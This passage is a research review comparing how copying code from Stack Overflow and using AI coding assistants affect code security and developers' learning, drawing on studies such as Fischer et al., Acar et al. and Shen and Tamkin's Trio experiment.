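Security researchers studied copying because a flaw in a popular answer could end up in thousands of products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this for Android. They collected about 4,000 snippets that used security functions, for example to encrypt data or connect safely to a server. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand and counted a snippet as insecure only if it was obviously weak, for instance if it used an outdated encryption method.

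The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label the rest. In a check on 272 snippets, it caught 65 of the 84 insecure ones and wrongly flagged seven secure ones. It labeled 30% of all the snippets as insecure. They then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for matching code, comparing the code's structure, not just its wording, so that small edits would not hide a copy.

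The researchers found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The second figure is high mostly because of a single snippet, which they found in 180,388 apps. When an app connects to a server, it should check a certificate to confirm the server's identity. The snippet replaces this check with methods that do nothing, so the app accepts any certificate. An attacker who controls the network can then pose as the user's bank. The researchers found the other insecure snippets in only 43,941 apps, about 3.4% of the total.

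This snippet's origin is also the hardest to establish. Its methods are nearly empty, so the researchers had little code to compare and looked for empty methods with matching names. A developer who wrote the same empty methods without visiting Stack Overflow would have counted as a copier.

Another result makes it more doubtful that the insecure code came from Stack Overflow. Of the apps with insecure connection code, 182,659 matched a snippet in a question and only 22,040 matched one in an answer, whereas visitors in the clipboard log copied far more from answers. People often post their own faulty code when they ask for help, so some of this code may have been in wide use before it reached the site. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the code on the site and in the apps could have come from a third source, but they still think Stack Overflow is the likely source because it was so popular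 and because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

Security warnings in the comments did not visibly stop insecure code from spreading. Insecure snippets with a warning appeared in more apps than those without one, and the snippet with the empty methods had warnings too. This is evidence against the idea that Stack Overflow readers could rely on other users' objections to protect them. People who copied the code may not have read the comments, or may have read them and used it anyway. The finding does not show that warnings encourage copying, because popular code attracts both more comments and more copying.

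Stack Overflow's content changes over time, which can make older results obsolete. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found 42 studies of the security of its snippets and repeated six of them on newer data. Four gave significantly different results. The two whose results still held both concerned the misuse of encryption functions in Java, and one was the Android study. Most of the 42 studies had no developers as participants, so they provided much more evidence about the code than about the people who used it.

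Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, read 400 posts about encryption in Java and found that 82% broke at least one security rule. The lower figure of 30% in the Android study covers many kinds of security code. For the same type of encryption, reviewers in that study labelled 159 of 189 snippets (84%) as insecure. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure examples from Stack Overflow reached Google's top results and received more clicks than secure ones.

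### An experiment with four sources of help

An experiment can show what would have happened if the same developers had looked for help elsewhere, which studies of repositories cannot. Acar, Backes and colleagues ran one, first published in 2016 in *You Get Where You're Looking for* and described again in 2017 in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*. They assigned 54 people with some experience of Android programming, most of them students, to four groups in rotation. One group could use only Stack Overflow, one only the official Android documentation, one only two books, and one anything on the web as well as the books.

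Each participant received an unfinished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes per task. One task was to store a user's password on the phone, which they could do in a way that kept other apps out or in a way that let any app read it. Every task had both a secure and an insecure solution that worked, and each source contained a secure one. The researchers did not tell participants that they were interested in security. They scored whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

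| Permitted source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |

The Stack Overflow group solved 67% of its tasks and the documentation group 40%, a statistically significant difference. Working solutions from the documentation and book groups were secure significantly more often than those from the Stack Overflow group. The usual summary is that Stack Overflow helps people write code that works but is less secure.

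The Stack Overflow and documentation groups attempted about the same number of tasks, and each produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group more often failed to produce a working solution. Developers will notice an unfinished feature, but they may not notice an insecure one until somebody exploits it. The group given books did best overall, although participants found books the hardest to use and only one person in the free-choice group opened one.

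The researchers also watched people work, and their notes are the most direct evidence about understanding in this literature. Several people in the Stack Overflow group struggled with the concepts. One of them scrolled through snippets and said, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it." People in the documentation and book groups could often explain correctly what a secure solution had to do, and sometimes sketched it in outline, but could not turn it into working code. If the researchers had scored explanations instead of programs, the groups might have ranked differently.

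One participant knowingly used an insecure snippet, saying "I know this is a very bad idea." This person had a deadline and perhaps did not much care about the security of a made-up app. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure. With so few professionals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in security.

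In the experiment, the Stack Overflow group made an average of 23 searches and opened 53 pages to complete four tasks, compared with 15 searches and 35 pages for the documentation group. Some of these pages turned out to be useless. People in the free-choice group tended to start with the documentation, then paste a snippet from Stack Overflow when time was running out.

Acar and colleagues examined the 41 relevant Stack Overflow pages participants had opened. Twenty contained ready-to-paste code, and on ten of these all of it was insecure. Only three of those ten pages discussed the risk, so even a careful reader of the other seven would have found no warning. This is hard to reconcile with the claim on the blog nmn.gl that readers came away from expert discussions knowing why a solution worked. That must have been true of some pages, but on this topic it depended a good deal on which page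 the search engine ranked first.

### The test that is missing

None of these studies tested whether people could find a planted fault in the code they had copied, or what they remembered of it once it was taken away. None followed people who copied a lot to see what they could later do alone. The experiment with the four sources comes closest, but participants had their source open the whole time, so it measured performance, not learning.

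The studies therefore cannot show whether copying from Stack Overflow harmed anyone's skills. People who defend AI by saying that the same worry about Stack Overflow came to nothing are assuming something these studies did not test. The software industry carried on, but developers in those years still did most of the work around each snippet themselves, which may have preserved their skills. Critics of AI who say that Stack Overflow's users learned from what they copied are also relying on something these studies did not test.

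That test is getting harder to run. New questions on Stack Overflow have fallen since their peak in 2014, so a researcher who asked students to work only with the site today would be testing them on an ageing archive, and some of them may never have used it before. The fall does not measure copying directly, since most of the people who copied in 2021 were not logged in. AI cannot explain all of the fall, because the peak came seven years before GitHub Copilot.

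## Studies that compare AI assistants with older sources of help

Since 2023, researchers have compared AI assistants with older sources of help, usually by giving similar people the same task but different sources. Most wanted to know which source helps people get more done. In *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity*, Mohamed, Assi and Guizani (2026) reviewed 39 studies published by the end of 2024 and found that less searching for code was a commonly reported benefit. Learning theory suggests that searching less may also hinder learning. Mohamed and colleagues also found few studies that follow developers over time.

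### Output with ChatGPT and with Stack Overflow

The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because they used much weaker models than today's. In *Which is a better programming assistant?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) let 23 students use ChatGPT and 21 use Stack Overflow. They used a questionnaire about grades and experience to try to form groups of similar ability, rather than assigning students at random.

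On three algorithm puzzles, such as counting the prime numbers up to a given limit as fast as possible, the ChatGPT group averaged 38.7 points out of 100 and the Stack Overflow group averaged 5.0. The ChatGPT group also scored higher at writing a program that used existing libraries to read text from images (56.2 against 27.4). But the Stack Overflow group scored higher when the students had to repair faulty programs (84.2 against 65.9).

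An average of 5.0 suggests that the Stack Overflow users found almost nothing they could use, and Liu and colleagues concluded from a survey of the participants that the site lacked relevant questions. The puzzles therefore show little about copying. The debugging result looks more relevant, because finding faults is a common test of comprehension. However, the students could consult their source of help while debugging, and survey participants said Stack Overflow was good at explaining specific error messages. Only six people attempted one of the two debugging tasks. The ChatGPT of 2023 also couldn't search the web, so the result may not apply to current coding agents. Nobody later tested what the students could do without help.

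In *Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) had 39 volunteers from a university database course each write two queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. For one query, all of them used a course chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and was instructed not to give exact answers. For the other, 21 students searched the web, mostly ending up on coding blogs and forums such as Stack Overflow, and 18 used ordinary ChatGPT.

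Students sent the course chatbot more than twice as many messages as they sent ChatGPT or a search engine. The quality of their final queries was somewhat higher with either chatbot, but it did not differ significantly between the three sources. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Withholding the answer made students ask more questions without any visible harm to their work, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure long-term learning, so this doesn't mean the students learned more. They suggested that future researchers test whether a ready-made solution teaches less than the clues people get from a search.

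Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared the code itself, without participants. They took Java security questions from Stack Overflow, with answers written between 2008 and 2017, and asked GPT-3.5 the same questions. They then scanned 108 matching pairs of snippets with CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of weakness.

CodeQL found 302 weaknesses in the Stack Overflow snippets and 248 in ChatGPT's. Hamer and colleagues describe this as 20% fewer, although the difference of 54 is 18% of 302. The totals differ significantly, but the number per snippet does not, and slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one weakness (87 against 83). Outdated encryption was the most common problem in both sets. ChatGPT more often wrote passwords or keys directly into the code.

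Pasting unchecked code from ChatGPT was about as risky as pasting it from Stack Overflow, which supports the parallel between them in that respect. The finding doesn't show which source people check more carefully. Only about a quarter of the weaknesses appeared in code from both sources, so a developer who had learned what to look for in Stack Overflow answers would still have missed many of ChatGPT's.

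### A human partner or GitHub Copilot

In pair programming, two developers work on the same problem at one computer, partly to learn from each other. In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI assistant replaces one of them. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students at Saarland University in Germany to work in pairs (six pairs) or alone with GitHub Copilot (seven students). Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing parts of a password manager written in Python. Those working alone said their thoughts aloud as they worked.

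The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone tried to close a gap in their knowledge. Pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, and Copilot users averaged 18. The pairs also talked about a wider range of subjects, while 84% of the Copilot users' episodes concerned the code itself. The researchers then classified how each episode ended. In some, the person understood the point, and in others they accepted a suggestion on trust, with a remark such as "Fine with me". Episodes with Copilot ended in trust more than twice as often as episodes with a human partner. Human partners distracted each other more, and about one in eight of their episodes ended because they had moved on to something else.

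Some participants also learned something from Copilot that they had not asked about. Most did not know the database library and forgot that a program has to commit its changes to save them. When Copilot suggested the missing line in one function, participants who read it realised that the other functions needed it too. So people can learn from generated code if they read it and think about where else it applies.

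Saarland University said in a press release, *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), that developers learn less from AI-generated code. Welter and colleagues did not measure this, since they analysed what people said during the session and gave them no test afterwards. Two people talking will say more than one person thinking aloud, and someone working alone has less reason to say that they have understood a suggestion. This could explain part of the difference in both trust and the number of episodes.

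The students used an early version of Copilot that mainly completed code, so they could not easily ask it questions as they would a colleague or a chat assistant. Both groups could also search the web. The results therefore suggest that people question an AI assistant less than they question a colleague, but not that they question it less than a Stack Overflow answer, since a web page also has no way to check whether they have understood it.

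### What students remembered after using ChatGPT or Google

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, came closer to the test missing from the research on Stack Overflow. They gave 59 computer science students in Sydney, nearly all beginners in C, up to 30 minutes to write three short functions, and analysed the results of 55. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off and the major AI sites blocked. The students then answered ten questions about general programming concepts and details of the solutions they had submitted, without seeing their code. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

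| Average result | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Score on the questions, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the questions, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Time spent on the three functions | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

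The ChatGPT group wrote better programs but remembered less about them. The groups' scores on the questions differed by a Cohen's d of a little over 0.7, which is fairly large. Neither group forgot much over the two days, so the difference must have arisen while they were working, as the generation effect would predict.

The Google group also spent almost eight minutes longer on the problems, and Bergh and Vassar cannot say whether the extra time or deeper engagement helped them remember. They chose not to adjust for time because ChatGPT itself had shortened the work. That makes sense for measuring the tool's overall effect, but it leaves open whether the ChatGPT users would have remembered as much if they had spent the saved minutes studying their solutions. The questions also tested recall, which favours people who typed the code themselves, and participants did not have to find a fault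 in the program or extend it.

The Google group is an imperfect match for people who copy from Stack Overflow, because most of its students were probably writing their own code with a search engine available. Half of the group claimed sole authorship of their code, and students did not have to search for anything. A student who had pasted a complete answer from Stack Overflow might have remembered as little as one who pasted an answer from ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 29 students pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar had not planned for this split, and they recommend that future experiments control how students use the tool.

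Some students struggled because they used a tool in an unsuitable way. One asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions, went back and forth with it without making progress, and ran out of time. Two members of the Google group also ran out of time after typing questions into the search engine as if it were a chatbot. Perhaps beginners increasingly lack the skill of searching the web for programming help.

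*ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) describes a small crossover experiment with a more favourable result for AI. Two groups took turns using ChatGPT on two assignments and answered questions about programming concepts after each. Total scores did not differ significantly after the first assignment, and the group with ChatGPT scored higher after the second, though only just significantly (p = 0.046). The experiment compared having ChatGPT with not having it, so it is less informative about web search. Some later randomised programming trials also allowed the group without AI to search the web, so they come close to comparing the old practice with the new one.

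### Web search and AI in other subjects

Experiments outside programming disagree. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun argue that an AI-written summary leaves people with shallower knowledge than a web search does, even when both give the same facts, because people no longer have to find and combine sources themselves. Seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total supported this, according to their abstract, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In one experiment, described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated advice without knowing whether its writers had used AI or web search. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

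Melumad and Yun think that AI is less suitable than web search for learning how to do things, which would include programming. But their participants rated the depth of their own knowledge, and readers judged what the participants wrote. Neither measure tested whether someone could carry out the task. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that the participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. A developer who will have to maintain the code has more reason to look beyond a summary.

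*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) randomly assigned 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with GPT-3.5 or Google. Those using GPT-3.5 made less mental effort but explored the subject in less depth. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) had 92 students learn with books, the web and ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT did not harm their understanding of the main concepts, but they retained less than they did with books.

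*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) already open on their computers. The others could use only traditional sources such as Google and Wikipedia. All the students then took a test without help.

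The group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068). Students with access to AI broke the rules more often during the first test, and their group's advantage shrank by almost half when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted doing so. Nobody broke the rules during the second test.

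Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and compared different kinds of users with the group that had no AI. Students wrote the second essay without AI. The differences below are in standard deviations, like Cohen's d.

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things or give feedback | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
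| For both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work for them | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they had no advantage. This fits the distinction between performance and learning, but that group probably had only six or seven people. The students also chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the essay may already have been less interested in the topic.

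Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other trials in which students took a test without AI, and a few of these had control groups that could search online. Gan and colleagues found that medical students who revised orthopaedics with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who used ordinary internet resources. Kavadella and colleagues reported a gain of 0.52 standard deviations for dental students compared with a conventional literature search. In a much larger trial, Franco and colleagues taught 572 people some Esperanto and found practically no difference between ChatGPT and web browsing.

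Differences in how students used the time that AI saved them may explain why the Sydney and Middlebury results conflict. At Middlebury, the instructions said that the main task was to learn, and both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. In Sydney, students could stop once their code worked, and the ChatGPT users stopped early. A developer with tickets to close is more like the Sydney students, unless somebody gives them a reason to keep reading after the program runs.

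## Randomised experiments on learning a new programming tool

The students in Sydney were mostly beginners doing exercises. Working developers more often have to learn something narrower, such as a library for a new project, usually while trying to finish a feature. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant interferes with this kind of learning. Shen did the research on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The company sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in the result they got.

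### Two tasks in Trio

Shen and Tamkin recruited programmers through a crowdworking platform and paid them $150 each. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior in its summary of the study, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

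The analysis covers 52 people, randomly assigned to two groups of 26. Everyone began with a short warm-up in ordinary Python, without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. They wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Both groups received instructions that explained the relevant parts of Trio with examples. One group also had a chat assistant beside the editor. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code, and could write a complete solution to either task. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and told them that a quiz would follow.

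Part of the first task was a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. A simplified solution looks like this:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    await trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello)
```

A Trio nursery runs functions side by side and waits until all have finished. If a developer forgets `await`, the greeting appears at once and Python warns that the program never awaited the pause. If they write `delayed_hello()` in the last line, Trio stops with an error because it needs the function itself, not the result of calling it. Newcomers easily make both mistakes, and the quiz tested the ideas behind them.

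The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points in total, and participants could not use AI. They had to explain concepts, work out what code would do, and find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

### How large the difference was

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). It finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

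Shen and Tamkin report the gap in scores as 17%, but their figures give 15.4% (4.15 points out of 27). The 17 probably comes from the group averages, which Anthropic gives as 50% and 67%. However, the chart description on the same page gives the second average as about 65%, which fits the 4.15 points better. Shen and Tamkin's revision of 1 February 2026 didn't resolve the discrepancy; it only corrected typos in a table of participants' characteristics and a broken link. The gap is therefore 15 to 17 percentage points. "17% lower" understates the relative difference, since the AI group earned roughly a quarter fewer points than the other group.

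The group without AI could search the web, according to the paper's discussion section. But Shen and Tamkin chose Trio partly because it is less well known than Python's standard library for the same purpose, judging by the number of Stack Overflow questions about each. Participants who searched for help would have found fewer snippets to paste and probably relied more on the instructions and documentation. The result is therefore better evidence of how using AI compares with working things out from examples than of how it compares with copying from Stack Overflow.

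The finding about time also depends on hints that Shen and Tamkin added after a pilot with 20 people. In the pilot, the AI group was significantly faster, and only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks. Recordings showed the group without AI struggling with parts of Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text. The main experiment included hints about these, which removed some of the routine work that AI is good at. Some people also took a long time to write their requests to the AI, up to 11 minutes in total. On familiar or repetitive work, AI would probably have saved more time.

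### Errors as practice

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Of the 12 people who completed both tasks without an error, ten were in the AI group. The group without AI also had many more errors specific to Trio, such as a forgotten `await`.

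The quiz results fit this explanation. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code, which both groups had done during the tasks. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and each type of question had only a few items. They also did not vary the number of errors at random. Testing the explanation properly would require giving one group an assistant that makes mistakes, or one that lets people run into errors before it helps.

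Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it does not seem to improve learning. Nine people in the AI group pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand. The typists took about as long as people without AI, but their quiz scores were not noticeably better than those of people who pasted. This is consistent with the generation effect, which concerns producing an answer rather than transcribing one. Mental effort may better explain differences in learning. In the Sydney experiment, Bergh and Vassar found that both groups reported the same mental effort on the first and easiest function, but as the functions got harder, effort rose much less among the students with ChatGPT.

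### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
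| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find faults or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people, the three higher-scoring patterns average about 69% and the three lower-scoring ones about 33%. The 12 people in the higher-scoring patterns therefore did at least as well on average as the group without AI, and the other 12 account for the whole deficit. This split suggests but does not prove that developers can keep the assistant and avoid the harm by asking it questions.

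The data cannot support that conclusion. The groups contained two to seven people, and the 86% is the average of two people's scores. Participants also chose how to work. Someone who is curious about Trio, or quick to grasp it, will tend to ask better questions and would probably have scored well without AI. The people who kept asking for help with debugging may have done so because they were already lost, which would explain both the requests and the score of 24%. Anthropic itself says that the analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

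Researchers have to assign the pattern of use to find out whether it affects learning. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards more active use of the same AI tool, for instance through a tutor that withholds answers or a requirement to take notes. This raised later test scores in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam results. So how people use AI probably affects what they learn, but by less than the table suggests, and advice alone may not be enough to improve learning.

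Few people in the Trio experiment delegated everything. Of the 25 whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and only 16 asked the assistant to write any code. The average result therefore comes from developers who had an assistant and often used it to learn. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the gap would have been larger if everyone had used the assistant only to generate code.

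### When the group without AI uses AI

The main experiment might have missed the difference if it had used another recruitment platform. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, typically by copying the instructions out and pasting finished code back in. Shen and Tamkin gave explicit warnings in the second pilot, with 107 people, but about 25% still broke the rule. Some also used AI on the quiz. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could require screen recordings, which confirmed that participants were following the rules.

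If people in the group without AI secretly use it, the measured effect is usually smaller than the real one. Suppose that using AI lowers a learner's score by 15 points, and 30% of the group without AI secretly use it in the same way. That group's average falls by 4.5 points, so the researchers measure a gap of only 10.5 points. If people also use AI on the test, their scores are a poor measure of what they have learned.

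Removing participants who used AI despite being assigned to work without it doesn't solve the problem. People are perhaps more likely to cheat when they find the work hard, so those who remain in the group without AI may be more capable than the AI group, which would exaggerate the harm from AI. Trials that recruit people online and only ask them not to use AI could overstate or understate the harm, so it is worth checking whether the researchers monitored participants.

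### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied another possible harm, that people stop trying. Their three online experiments had 1,222 participants and involved no programming. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

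On these last problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison has the flaw described above, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. The analysis left out fewer than 5% of the AI group but about a quarter of the other group, probably including many of its weakest members.

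Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second, larger experiment in which they selected people by a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77% (d = 0.20, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The gap was larger again in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, against 89% and 1% in the control group. The AI group performed worse in all three experiments, but the evidence that it also persisted less is weaker than the paper's title implies.

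In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. This resembles the patterns in the Trio experiment and has the same weakness, which is that people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they did not use it solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it. Neither group used AI, so the difference must come from the kind of person who declines help, or from chance. Either may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, although all the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

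These experiments do not demonstrate skill loss, because fifteen minutes with an AI system cannot make adults forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while the others had suddenly lost a tool they had got used to. Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, so skipping problems did not reduce their pay. A developer who has to repair a program has better reasons to persist. Still, debugging often means staying with a problem after several ideas have failed, and a tool that makes people less willing to do that would make them worse at debugging even if they had forgotten nothing.

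### Trials that found no harm

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, ran a much longer trial and found little sign of harm. They taught Python to 69 children and teenagers aged 10 to 17, none of whom had written text-based code before. The researchers tested them on Scratch, a language in which beginners snap blocks together, and used the scores to form two groups of similar ability. Over seven 90-minute sessions, the learners worked through up to 45 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, they wrote a short program, and one group could have Codex, an early OpenAI model, generate it from a description. In the second, both groups changed a working program without AI.

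While Codex was available, the learners who had it scored 80% on writing programs, compared with 44% for those who didn't. In about half of the tasks where learners used Codex, they submitted its code unchanged.

A day after the training ended, all the learners took a test without Codex. The two groups scored about the same on writing programs (61% with earlier access to Codex, 63% without) and on changing them (60% and 59%). A week later the Codex group was ahead on both, by 9 and 13 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. The advantage came from the half of learners who had done better on the Scratch test. In that half, those who had used Codex scored 86% on writing programs a week later, compared with 63% for those who hadn't. In the weaker half there was hardly any difference.

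The design of the lessons may explain why delegation did so little damage. Learners had to read each finished program closely enough to change it, even when Codex had written it. This resembles an explanation gate, which makes people explain generated code before they can use it. Human instructors also checked every submission and sent faulty ones back with comments. Learners who gave up on a task saw a correct solution, so the group without Codex received finished code too. A developer using an AI system at work has none of this unless the team arranges it.

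*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments at a German university that came closer to unsupervised learning. Students with little or no experience of Python spent 45 minutes on a self-guided course of short explanations and exercises, and half of them could ask GPT-3.5 for help. Everyone then took a test without AI and earned one euro for each correct answer. In the first experiment, with 107 students, those who had AI during the course answered 5.4 more questions correctly than on a test at the start, and the others answered 4.8 more. In the second, with 69 students, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was statistically significant.

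During the first experiment, Lehmann and colleagues discovered that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, and they enabled it for the second. Students with AI sent it an average of 7.7 messages in the second experiment, compared with 4.5 in the first. Nearly all the extra messages were requests for solutions, and the number of requests for explanations hardly changed. When students asked for a solution, they had not yet attempted the exercise 42% of the time.

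The students who could paste got through more exercises, but they answered 1.4 fewer questions correctly on the final test than students in the first experiment who had covered the same number of exercises. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that pasting let students cover more topics but understand each one less well, and that the two effects cancelled out. This is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers ran the experiments three weeks apart and did not randomly assign students between them. They also adjusted for how far students got through the course, which the AI had itself affected.

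In Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment, participants who typed out generated code learned no more than those who pasted it. But in the German experiments, having to type seems to have discouraged people from asking for finished code, which suggests why copying and pasting might matter. A coding agent removes even the small effort of pasting.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Learners | Practice with or without AI | Test without AI | Result for the AI group |
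|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Soon afterwards | 15 to 17 points lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | 11 fraction problems | Straight afterwards | 6 points lower |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 children and teenagers | Seven 90-minute sessions | One day and one week later | No significant difference |
| Lehmann and colleagues, both experiments | 176 students | 45 minutes | Straight afterwards | No significant difference |

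Some of the disagreement may be chance. With 52 people, a measured d of 0.74 is compatible with a true harm from about 0.2 to 1.3. The result for writing programs on the day after Kazemitabaar's course is compatible with a harm of up to about 0.5, so a moderate harm would fit both. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the rest of the disagreement, because the German results and the test a week after Kazemitabaar's course slightly favour AI.

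Participants also had different incentives in the two trials. Lehmann and colleagues paid students for what they knew at the end and kept everyone working for the full 45 minutes, so students with AI could spend any time they saved on further exercises. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to hurry. One of their participants wrote afterwards that the assistant had made them lazy and that they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they would have without it.

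How the group without AI coped matters just as much, because removing a difficulty does little harm if the learner wouldn't have overcome it anyway. Experienced programmers who met a Trio error could usually work out what it meant, so the error was what Bjork calls a desirable difficulty. Many of the children without Codex got stuck, and scored 44% on the programs they tried to write.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues found the benefit among learners who already knew more. Lehmann and colleagues likewise found that AI helped students with more prior knowledge and harmed those with less, so AI does not consistently help beginners and harm experts. Perhaps people need some background to learn from code they did not write. Yet in the Trio experiment, people with the assistant scored lower at every level of experience. Those programmers had plenty of background, but they may have lacked a reason to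 use that knowledge.

The tests also differed. Shen and Tamkin asked many questions about faults and concepts, but none that required writing code. The children and the German students mostly had to write or change short programs like the ones they had practised. If using AI mainly weakens debugging, their tests could have missed it.

Averages across other studies do not settle the question. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials in various subjects and found that AI raised later scores, measured without AI, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, but many of those trials used AI systems that researchers had designed for teaching. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found ten studies that compared exam results after teaching with and without AI. Only four were true experiments, and all ten took their participants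 from schools and universities. The Trio experiment is therefore unusually direct evidence about working programmers, but it is a single experiment with 52 people.

### From an hour with Trio to a career

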